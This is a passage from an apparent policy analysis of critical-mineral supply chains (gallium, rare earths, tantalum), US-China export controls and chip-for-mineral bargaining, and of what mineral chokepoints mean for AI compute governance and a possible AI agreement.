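| Korea Zinc, South Korea | Gallium and germanium | About 15 and 10 | 2028 |

The gallium projects have a combined planned capacity of about 205 tonnes a year, more than the 169 tonnes that the world outside China used in 2022. Primary production outside China was about 9 tonnes in 2025. Judging by these plans, gallium is the easiest of these dependencies to end, and even half of the planned capacity would make a Chinese ban much less harmful.

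Heavy rare earths are further behind. Carester says its 600 tonnes equal 15% of world production, which implies a total of about 4,000 tonnes. MP's plant would add 5% of that total. Even with both plants running at full capacity, most of the world's supply would remain in China. MP also plans to use its output mainly in its own magnets, including those for electric car motors, so capacitor makers may get little of it.

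### Why investors hold back

Suppose a new plant makes 100 tonnes of dysprosium oxide a year and needs $600 a kilogram to cover its costs, including loan repayments. It would earn $150 million a year after these costs at the North American price of May 2026, which was $2,100 a kilogram, but would lose $36 million a year at $239 a kilogram.

China could cause that price drop without selling at a loss. Foreign buyers pay so much largely because export licenses are scarce. If MOFCOM granted licenses freely, prices abroad would drop toward the Chinese level, and the new plant would still have debts to repay. MP itself does not expect the unusually high prices of several medium and heavy rare earths to last.

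The Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* notes that Chinese producers have also pushed prices down by building more capacity than the market needs, which hurt projects elsewhere. This may be ordinary overinvestment rather than a plan to ruin competitors, but the risk to a lender is the same. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, told investors in November 2025 that most rare earth projects "simply will not work at virtually any price". His company competes with those projects, so he isn't neutral, but the history of gallium plants in Europe gives his claim some support.

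### The Pentagon's price floor

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with MP Materials removes much of this risk for that one company. It sets a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for MP's neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the main rare earth material in magnets (MP Materials, 2025). NdPr oxide cost about $63 a kilogram in China on the day of the announcement, according to Argus.

When the market price is below the floor, the Pentagon pays the difference:

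payment per kilogram = $110 − market price

At a market price of $70 a kilogram, the Pentagon would pay MP $40 a kilogram. MP expects to make 6,075 tonnes a year eventually, which would bring the yearly cost to $243 million. When the market price is above the floor, the Pentagon pays nothing and receives 30% of the excess, according to Wu.

| Market price per kilogram | Pentagon pays | Pentagon receives | MP ends up with |
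|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $50 | 0 | $110 |
| $70 | $40 | 0 | $110 |
| $100 | $10 | 0 | $110 |
| $130 | 0 | $6 | $124 |

Payments began in October 2025. MP earned $51.0 million from the price floor in the first three months, according to MP Materials (2026). In that quarter it made 718 tonnes of NdPr oxide and sold its NdPr for an average of about $62 a kilogram, which would account for only about $34 million. The agreement also covers NdPr still in concentrate, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025). MP had stopped selling concentrate to China and was adding to its stocks, so the Pentagon was probably also paying for NdPr that MP had not yet separated.

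The cost has since fallen because the market price has risen. For the last quarter of 2026, MP expected a market price of about $100 a kilogram and payments of roughly $8 a kilogram on about 1,000 tonnes of sales, or about $8 million in total.

The Pentagon also agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock and received a warrant to buy more shares. Together these would amount to 15% of the company. Some accounts wrongly put the stake at half. The Pentagon also agreed to lend $150 million for heavy rare earth separation, and guaranteed that all the magnets from a new factory, known as 10X, will have buyers for ten years. Two banks committed $1 billion to the factory, which MP plans to start up in late 2028. Private lenders were evidently willing to finance it once the government had taken on the price risk.

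The floor does not cover dysprosium, terbium or gallium. China does not require dual-use licences for NdPr, a light rare earth material, so the largest subsidy goes to the part of the supply that China currently restricts least. The floor still helps heavy rare earth supply indirectly, because a refinery needs income from light rare earths to stay open and separate the heavy ones.

The arrangement also depends on Congress. Wu estimated that the floor would cost about $300 million a year at a market price of $60, while the Pentagon had requested only $266 million for the fund most likely to pay for it. Wu also found no sign of competitive bidding. MP is guaranteed $110 while rivals without a floor have to sell at the market price, which could discourage the competition that would eventually bring costs down.

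China could raise the cost to American taxpayers by lowering its prices. With MP at full output, a $10 drop would cost the Pentagon about $61 million a year, but it would cost Chinese producers more because they sell far more NdPr. MP would still receive $110, so a price war against it would have little point.

### Pax Silica and FORGE

The United States has also set up two international groups. Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished servers. At least ten countries had signed its declaration by early 2026, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and Britain. Members endorse shared aims, but the declaration doesn't oblige them to buy a given amount of metal or pay for a refinery. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which lead in advanced chips and the machines that make them, took part without signing. *Pax Silica*, a paper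 by Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, found no official explanation of how signatories' duties differ from those of other participants.

The Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement, or FORGE, followed in February 2026, at a meeting of more than 50 countries in Washington. FORGE replaced the Minerals Security Partnership and coordinates mineral policies and projects. At the meeting, Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading zone with minimum prices, protected by tariffs against cheaper imports. Buyers, rather than taxpayers, would then pay for the price floor, which could cover every producer in the zone. The floor would also raise costs for manufacturers, who could avoid them by moving outside the zone, so the zone would work only if most of the large buying countries joined.

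Plants take so long to build that none prompted by either group could be producing yet. The groups contributed little to the projects nearest to production. Lynas made its first dysprosium before either group existed, and MP, Carester and the Australian gallium project all had government backing by October 2025. Individual deals between governments and companies have so far done more to move supply than the groups have.

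Byrappa and colleagues think broader membership could close most of the gaps in Pax Silica's supply chain, but they expect China to continue to dominate rare earth refining. Membership does little to protect supply from war. Qatar is a member, but the war with Iran still cut off its helium.

### Minerals from other war zones

Some alternatives to Chinese supply are in countries at war. On December 4, 2025, the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace accord in Washington, and the United States signed economic agreements with both governments. The agreement with Congo gives American companies the right to make the first offer for certain mining assets. M23, which is not a party to the accord, captured Uvira, a city in South Kivu, within a week of the ceremony.

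These agreements have changed little for tantalum so far, because M23 still holds Rubaya. American finance has gone largely to copper and cobalt projects, including a railway from Congo's southeast to the Angolan port of Lobito. The southeast is far from M23's front, so the investment probably doesn't fund the rebels, but it doesn't supply coltan from Rubaya either. More processing in Rwanda could even make tracing harder if smuggled Congolese ore went into the same smelter as Rwandan ore.

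In November 2026 the US State Department published a strategy for Myanmar that aims to increase American influence and possibly gain access to the country's rare earths. It calls for "at least three major commercial or investment deals valued above $5 million each", according to Devdiscourse. Three deals of that size would total about $15 million, or 1% of what China paid for Myanmar's rare earths in 2023. DCI Group, which lobbies for Myanmar's military-led government, called the goal modest and urged Washington to treat the country as a critical minerals priority.

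That government cannot provide access to the main mines because the KIO controls them. An American company could buy a license from the government for land in Chipwi but be unable to send anyone there. The ore would also need a route that avoids China and a refinery able to separate it. DCI Group itself concedes that Chinese companies have advantages "that will not be easily displaced".

India has approached both the KIA and Myanmar's government. *PRC and India vie for Influence on Rebel Militias in Myanmar* (Rejwan, 2026) reports that the state-owned miner IREL and a private company, Midwest Advanced Materials, took part in talks in September 2025 about getting rare earths from KIA territory. The talks became public ten days after Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Myanmar's military leader, Min Aung Hlaing. Modi and Min Aung Hlaing, by then president, met again in New Delhi on June 1, 2026.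 They agreed to cooperate on mining but signed no supply agreement.

India borders Kachin, but mountains separate them and no transport route links the mines to India. S&P Global also quotes Volodymyr Berezhniy, the head of an American minerals company, who says India cannot yet process this ore. The Indian government plans to finish four mineral processing parks by 2030–31. Even then, a manufacturer would struggle to approve the source because, in Berezhniy's words, it "cannot qualify and audit a frontier militia as a tier-one supplier".

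The KIA has wanted closer ties with India since the 1980s to reduce its dependence on China. But selling rare earths to India would not replace the food, fuel and other goods that cross the Chinese border, and Beijing has closed that border before. Rejwan expects strong Chinese opposition and gives India little chance of success.

### Would investment end the wars or pay for them?

Supporters of these deals argue that a mine gives both sides something to lose. A legal mine needs years of calm to earn back its owners' investment, employs people who might otherwise join an armed group, and pays taxes that a government can spend openly. The investor's home country also gains influence. The State Department says it is encouraging Myanmar to work toward "a genuine peace process", and it could hold back investment if the fighting continues.

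China has shown that economic influence can stop some fighting. It suspended trade with the TNLA in Shan State and sent the group warning letters before the TNLA accepted a ceasefire in October 2025, according to Rejwan. Six months earlier, China had made another group give up the city of Lashio. These ceasefires suited Beijing and the military but settled none of the disputes behind the war. China also controlled the border, an advantage no American or Indian investor would have.

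Critics reply that the money goes to whoever holds the mine, so a more valuable mine is more worth fighting for. Events in both countries support this view, since buyers rewarded armed groups for capturing mines, intentionally or not. Chinese mining companies came to terms with the KIO after it took Pangwa, and coltan traders paid M23 after it took Rubaya.

The case for investment is stronger where one side holds the area securely, as Congo's government does in the southeast. In contested areas, the evidence favors critics of investment. An American deal with Myanmar's government for the Kachin mines would give the military another reason to retake them, and an Indian deal with the KIO would help the group pay to defend them.

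## What do mineral chokepoints mean for compute governance?

Minerals are a poor tool for controlling AI directly. They matter to compute governance mainly because China can withhold them in response to American chip restrictions.

### The four properties of compute

AI developers need computing power (compute), data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the four and finds compute the easiest to govern, because it alone rates highly on four properties.

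Compute is detectable, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that can be as large as several football fields. In 2023, only about 140 data centers worldwide were in the size class used to train GPT-4. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. But anyone can copy a published algorithm with almost no effort, and the US government tried and failed to restrict one, the RSA encryption method, in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory, while nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. Finally, a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, dominate the supply chain.

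These properties have limits. A government could hide a data center underground, and finding one doesn't reveal which models run there. The properties also help much more with governing a model's training than its later use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

### Do minerals pass the same tests?

The table applies the four tests to gallium, terbium and tantalum. The entries for the minerals are judgments based on what is known about their sources, uses and smuggling routes.

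| Test | AI chips | Gallium | Terbium | Tantalum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Yes, in large data centers | Hardly, since a year's US supply fits on one truck | The mines, but not the metal | The mines, but often not the smuggled ore |
| Can a supplier deny it to a chosen user? | Mostly | Partly, but middlemen can resell it | Partly, but it also travels inside magnets | Hardly, since many countries mine or refine it |
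| Does the quantity indicate how much AI a user can run? | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Do a few suppliers dominate? | Yes | Yes, China makes 99% | Yes, China separates most of it | Partly, since Congo mines about half |

Concentrated supply is the minerals' strongest point as a tool for compute governance, and gallium's supply is as concentrated as that of chips. But the quantity of a mineral sold doesn't show how much AI hardware will be made, because a shipment looks the same whatever the buyer plans to make. AI accelerators have one main use, while gallium also goes into phone chargers, LED lamps and radar, terbium mostly into magnets for cars and turbines, and tantalum into phones and jet engines.

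The amounts that AI needs are also tiny. Suppose a government wants to stop a rival from building a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server. If each server has 3,000 tantalum capacitors and each capacitor contains 0.1 grams of tantalum, the cluster needs

12,500 × 3,000 × 0.1 g = 3.75 tonnes

The world mined about 2,500 tonnes of tantalum in 2025, so this is 0.15% of a year's output. To keep the rival from getting it, the government would have to cut off almost every tantalum buyer in that country, including phone makers and suppliers of hospital equipment. Gallium would be even harder to restrict. If each accelerator needed 100 gallium nitride transistors, and a wafer with less than a gram of gallium yielded 2,000 of them, the whole cluster's transistors would contain less than five kilograms of gallium. Production waste would multiply the amount needed, but it would still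 fit in a car.

Chips can also record their own use, whereas laboratory analysis of a coltan sample can at most identify the deposit it came from. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Nvidia's H100 accelerators already contain counters that track the operations they perform. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, so a determined owner could probably tamper with them, but regulators could use them as a starting point.

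China's licensing system is the best counterexample, because applicants must name the end user and the purpose, so China could in principle refuse metal for AI and sell it for everything else. This could work for chipmaking machines, which have one purpose and few makers, but it would work badly for a Japanese company that buys dysprosium oxide and sells the same capacitors to makers of servers, cars and medical scanners. MOFCOM would have to either trust the company's promises about its customers or cut it off completely.

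Sastry and colleagues compare compute governance with the rules on nuclear materials. Full international inspections of uranium begin only once it is pure enough for enrichment or making fuel, because ore is still many difficult steps from a weapon. Chip fabrication is comparable to enrichment, and gallium to ore. Gallium is an even worse place to start controls than uranium ore, because it has many important uses outside AI chips, while uranium has few outside reactors and weapons.

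### Chip controls and mineral controls

American chip controls depend heavily on foreign companies, including TSMC, ASML and the South Korean makers of high-bandwidth memory. Washington can restrict what these companies sell to China because their factories and machines use American technology, and because allied governments have mostly cooperated. China's strength is at the start of the supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment describes each country as trying to slow the other's technology, the United States by withholding finished chips and China by withholding the materials for making them.

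China's controls copy the American ones in several ways. Both countries claim authority over goods made abroad with their technology or materials. China's 2023 ban on exporting machinery for making rare earth magnets resembles American restrictions on chipmaking machines, as the Carnegie Endowment points out.

The timing also suggests retaliation. The gallium ban of December 2024 came a day after new American chip restrictions. The October 2025 package came less than two weeks after Washington issued the affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries in which they own at least a 50% stake. Before the rule, a blacklisted company could get around the chip controls by buying through a subsidiary.

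### What did Washington and Beijing trade?

American officials have said that AI chips were part of the 2025 talks on rare earths. The written terms that followed the Busan summit that autumn do not mention AI chips.

| Date | American step | Chinese step | Evidence of a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Promised licenses for Nvidia's H20 | Was already releasing more magnets | American officials' statements |
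| November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year | Suspended the October package and the gallium ban | Both sides' steps appear in one published list |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Opened the way for H200 sales | None announced | Inference from timing |
| November 2026 | Tightened chip rules | Extended both suspensions by about two months | None, and the American step went the other way |

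In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, an accelerator designed to stay within earlier export limits. The same month, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. In June, after talks in London, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a "quid pro quo" of AI chips for rare earths, according to Pakistan Today's *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved*. Other American restrictions were openly part of a trade, however. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington would lift its latest countermeasures, including curbs on ethane, once China began delivering rare earths, according to Fortune's *Lutnick says US China trade truce deals imminent* (2025).

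Nvidia announced in July that it expected to sell the H20 in China again. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick told reporters, according to The Japan Times. A week later, he said the United States had offered to remove the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets (Export Compliance Daily, *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm*, 2025). Bessent also called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in the talks. Two senior congressional Democrats quoted him in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). They pointed out that the head of the US export control agency had testified in June that controls were based on national security and foreign policy, and had denied approving any to gain leverage.

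These statements are good evidence that the H20 came up in the talks, but weaker evidence that China supplied magnets in return for it. China's rare earth exports had begun to recover in June, before the announcement, though Washington may have made the offer privately by then. Officials also gave other reasons for the decision. Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and comparable to Huawei's best. According to a New York Times report cited in the Democrats' letter, Trump made the decision during an hour-long meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. If the administration had given way to Nvidia, it would have had a reason to present the decision as part of a bargain with China. TechCentral's *Trump U-turn on Nvidia spurs talk of grand bargain with China* (2025) reported that some observers saw the start of a "grand bargain", but they were speculating about where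 the talks might lead.

The Busan terms are better documented. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's promises to suspend the October package and to issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The United States also promised to suspend the affiliates rule for one year, so minerals and a rule that supports chip controls were part of the same deal. But the list also covers tariffs, fentanyl, soybeans and shipbuilding, and it doesn't specify which concession was made in return for which.

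It is also an American account, and the two governments have sometimes described their deals differently. The White House said China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, yet the April 2025 licensing rules stayed in force and were holding back some exports six months later, according to Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win*. After a summit in May 2026, the White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. S&P Global (2026) found no mention of a rare earth deal in Beijing's follow-up statements.

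The link is weakest for the H200, a much more powerful chip. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Under a rule issued in January, the US government reviews applications case by case, has the chips tested in the United States first, and charges 25%, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia mandates full upfront payments for H200 orders in China* (2026). The announcement came about five weeks after Busan, so it may look like a delayed concession in return for rare earths.

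If Washington allowed H200 sales as a concession to Beijing, China made little use of it. An American official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s there, according to Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026). By May, Washington had approved several buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies had pulled back on instructions from Beijing, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. In July another official said that shipments had been "very few" against about $10 billion in approved licenses, according to AlgeriaTech, which cites CNBC. Beijing may have wanted Washington to give up the restriction in principle, or it may have cared more about protecting its own chipmakers. Washington also seems to have caused some of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026)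 mentions reports that the head of the export control agency was reviewing every application himself.

In November 2026 Washington tightened its rules again, requiring data centers in other countries to get a license to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licenses, with an exception for American-owned customers. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

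China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later it extended the suspension of the gallium ban, which a researcher at a Chinese trade institute told the Global Times showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". In August China had responded to other American measures by restricting drone parts but not minerals, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). It was less restrained in June, when it put MP Materials on its control list. Both suspensions are due to expire in January, so China can still use minerals to respond to the November rule.

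### Are chip controls worth the retaliation?

Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that most of the benefits of chip controls are still to come. He forecast that the United States would have about three times as many AI accelerators as China at the end of 2025. But China could still match the largest American training clusters, then about 100,000 GPUs, by pooling imported, smuggled and domestic chips. By 2030, experts expect a single leading model to require millions of GPUs, more than China could assemble this way. If so, giving up the controls to end a temporary mineral shortage would be a mistake.

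The known harm from retaliation is modest so far. The USGS model predicts small losses, though only for the American economy, and no chipmaker has reported closing a plant because of China's controls. The Democrats' letter points to a diplomatic risk in trading away the American controls, because allies asked to give up sales to China may doubt that Washington is sincere. The case for keeping those controls would be stronger if the gap between the largest American and Chinese clusters kept widening while mineral shortages stayed mild. It would be much weaker if a long mineral ban stopped server production.

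Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) considers the controls a weakening tool. Smugglers get around them, and developers such as China's DeepSeek have learned to do more with fewer chips. It recommends combining them with limits on training compute and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 GPUs to train today would take

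100,000 / 3³ ≈ 3,700

three years later. A control that keeps China from assembling 100,000 GPUs would therefore only delay a model of that level.

But the same algorithms also help the side with more chips, so the controls can preserve a lead even if they can't keep any particular capability out of reach. Chatham House's objection is more or less serious depending on what the controls are for. Harithas has the better argument if the aim is to stay ahead, but efficiency gains are a serious problem if the aim is to keep everyone from building a dangerous system. Barnett thinks such gains would eventually make compute-based governance infeasible. The skeptics' case would be stronger if Chinese developers matched the best American models with far fewer chips. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 also supports their case, but the evidence is ambiguous because China may be accepting slower AI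 progress now to build up its own chip industry.

One reasonable defense of the H20 decision is that US chip controls are losing strength, so they are worth more in a trade now than later. But China's mineral controls are losing strength too. The Carnegie Endowment argues that each use of them pushes buyers to accept the cost of finding other suppliers, and companies already plan several gallium plants outside China. China can also let a suspension of its controls expire after two months, when Nvidia can't take back the chips it has sold. Washington should therefore be wary of exchanging chips for anything short of delivered metal or licenses that China can't easily withdraw.

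### Could mutual dependence support an agreement on AI?

The two countries' power to harm each other, which the Carnegie Endowment calls "mutually assured disruption", may also restrain them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in November 2026 that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The truce has survived several disputes. The 2026 summits extended it, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In September, during the truce, the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

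Dependence could also help enforce an agreement to limit dangerous AI. Any such agreement needs a penalty for cheating, and Barnett lists credible deterrence among the requirements for such a regime. The United States could penalize China by withholding chips, but without its minerals, China would have much less to withhold if the United States cheated. Minerals could thus make an agreement more balanced by giving each side a penalty that hurts the other but stops well short of force.

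Both governments already use these tools for other purposes, which makes them less useful for enforcing a treaty. A threat to stop gallium sales over an illegal training run would have little effect if China had already stopped them over tariffs. Stockpiles would also delay the harm from a cutoff, perhaps until after the training run had finished. Cutting off minerals is only a way to punish violations, so a treaty would need another way to detect them. Ansari finds that the chip-based mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, such as tamper-resistant metering, are the least developed.

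The best evidence for this position would be a written agreement that made supplies of chips or minerals depend on commitments about AI. The Busan list contains no such condition. A truce that held through serious chip disputes would be weaker evidence, since leaders may keep it for other reasons, such as soybean exports or the stock market. The truce has so far held through one such dispute, over the November 2026 rule, but China has had less than three weeks to retaliate.

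China also has weaknesses in its mineral supply. Its natural resources minister, Wang Guanghua, has warned of "a high degree of external dependence" on some minerals, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Chinese refineries rely on heavy rare earth ore from Myanmar, and in 2026 Chinese server makers had to wait for tantalum capacitors, most of which come from foreign-owned companies. Washington would find it hard to exploit either weakness. It doesn't control the Kachin Independence Organisation's mines in Myanmar, and a long halt there would also hurt foreign buyers of Chinese magnets. It could press allies to withhold capacitors, but China refines much of the tantalum used in them and could withhold the powder. This dependence may make Beijing more cautious about a collapse in trade without giving Washington much leverage.

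### Does a secure mineral supply make AI harder to govern?

Barnett argues that governments can track new AI chips fairly easily because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. If production spread to more factories in more countries, inspectors would have more places to watch and more governments to persuade. He therefore recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated and selling chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept future inspections.

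His argument concerns chip factories and their machines. It applies to minerals only if separate mineral supplies lead to separate chip industries. That connection is weak for the West, because a gallium plant in Greece or a rare earth refinery in California gives no one the ability to make advanced chips, and the buyers would still depend on ASML and TSMC. The argument is stronger if the United States and its partners build a complete supply chain, from ore to servers, as the Pax Silica group intends, and China builds another. Neither could then easily learn how many chips the other makes. Even then, American chip controls would be a much larger cause of the split than new refineries. The controls have given China the reason to develop its own lithography machines, and Harithas reports that Huawei is said to be testing a prototype of the most advanced type.

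Two concentrated chip industries would also be easier to monitor than twenty scattered ones. Each government could count its own factories' output, but letting the other side check the count would be hard. Barnett points to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which allowed intrusive inspections despite deep distrust.

The case for securing minerals is more direct. A government that fears losing its supply of dysprosium may hesitate to enforce its chip rules, and something like this seems to have happened in 2025. The United States suspended its affiliates rule and China suspended its mineral controls as part of the same deal. For at least that year, blacklisted Chinese companies could again use subsidiaries that were not on the list. Washington would have had less reason to agree if it had reliable suppliers elsewhere. The same would apply to rules adopted for safety,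 such as a requirement that exported chips report their location.

Timing favors doing both. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of roughly five and a half to eight years. Refineries can add gallium recovery in one to three years. Governments could therefore reduce their dependence on Chinese gallium well before the meters were in place, without spreading chipmaking machines to more countries.

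However, secure mineral supplies would weaken the mutual dependence that may be holding the truce together. If China could no longer retaliate by restricting minerals, Washington could enforce its chip rules more freely, but it would have less reason to accept limits on American AI in return for limits on Chinese AI. This change would be slow, because China will probably dominate heavy rare earth separation for years after gallium stops being a problem.
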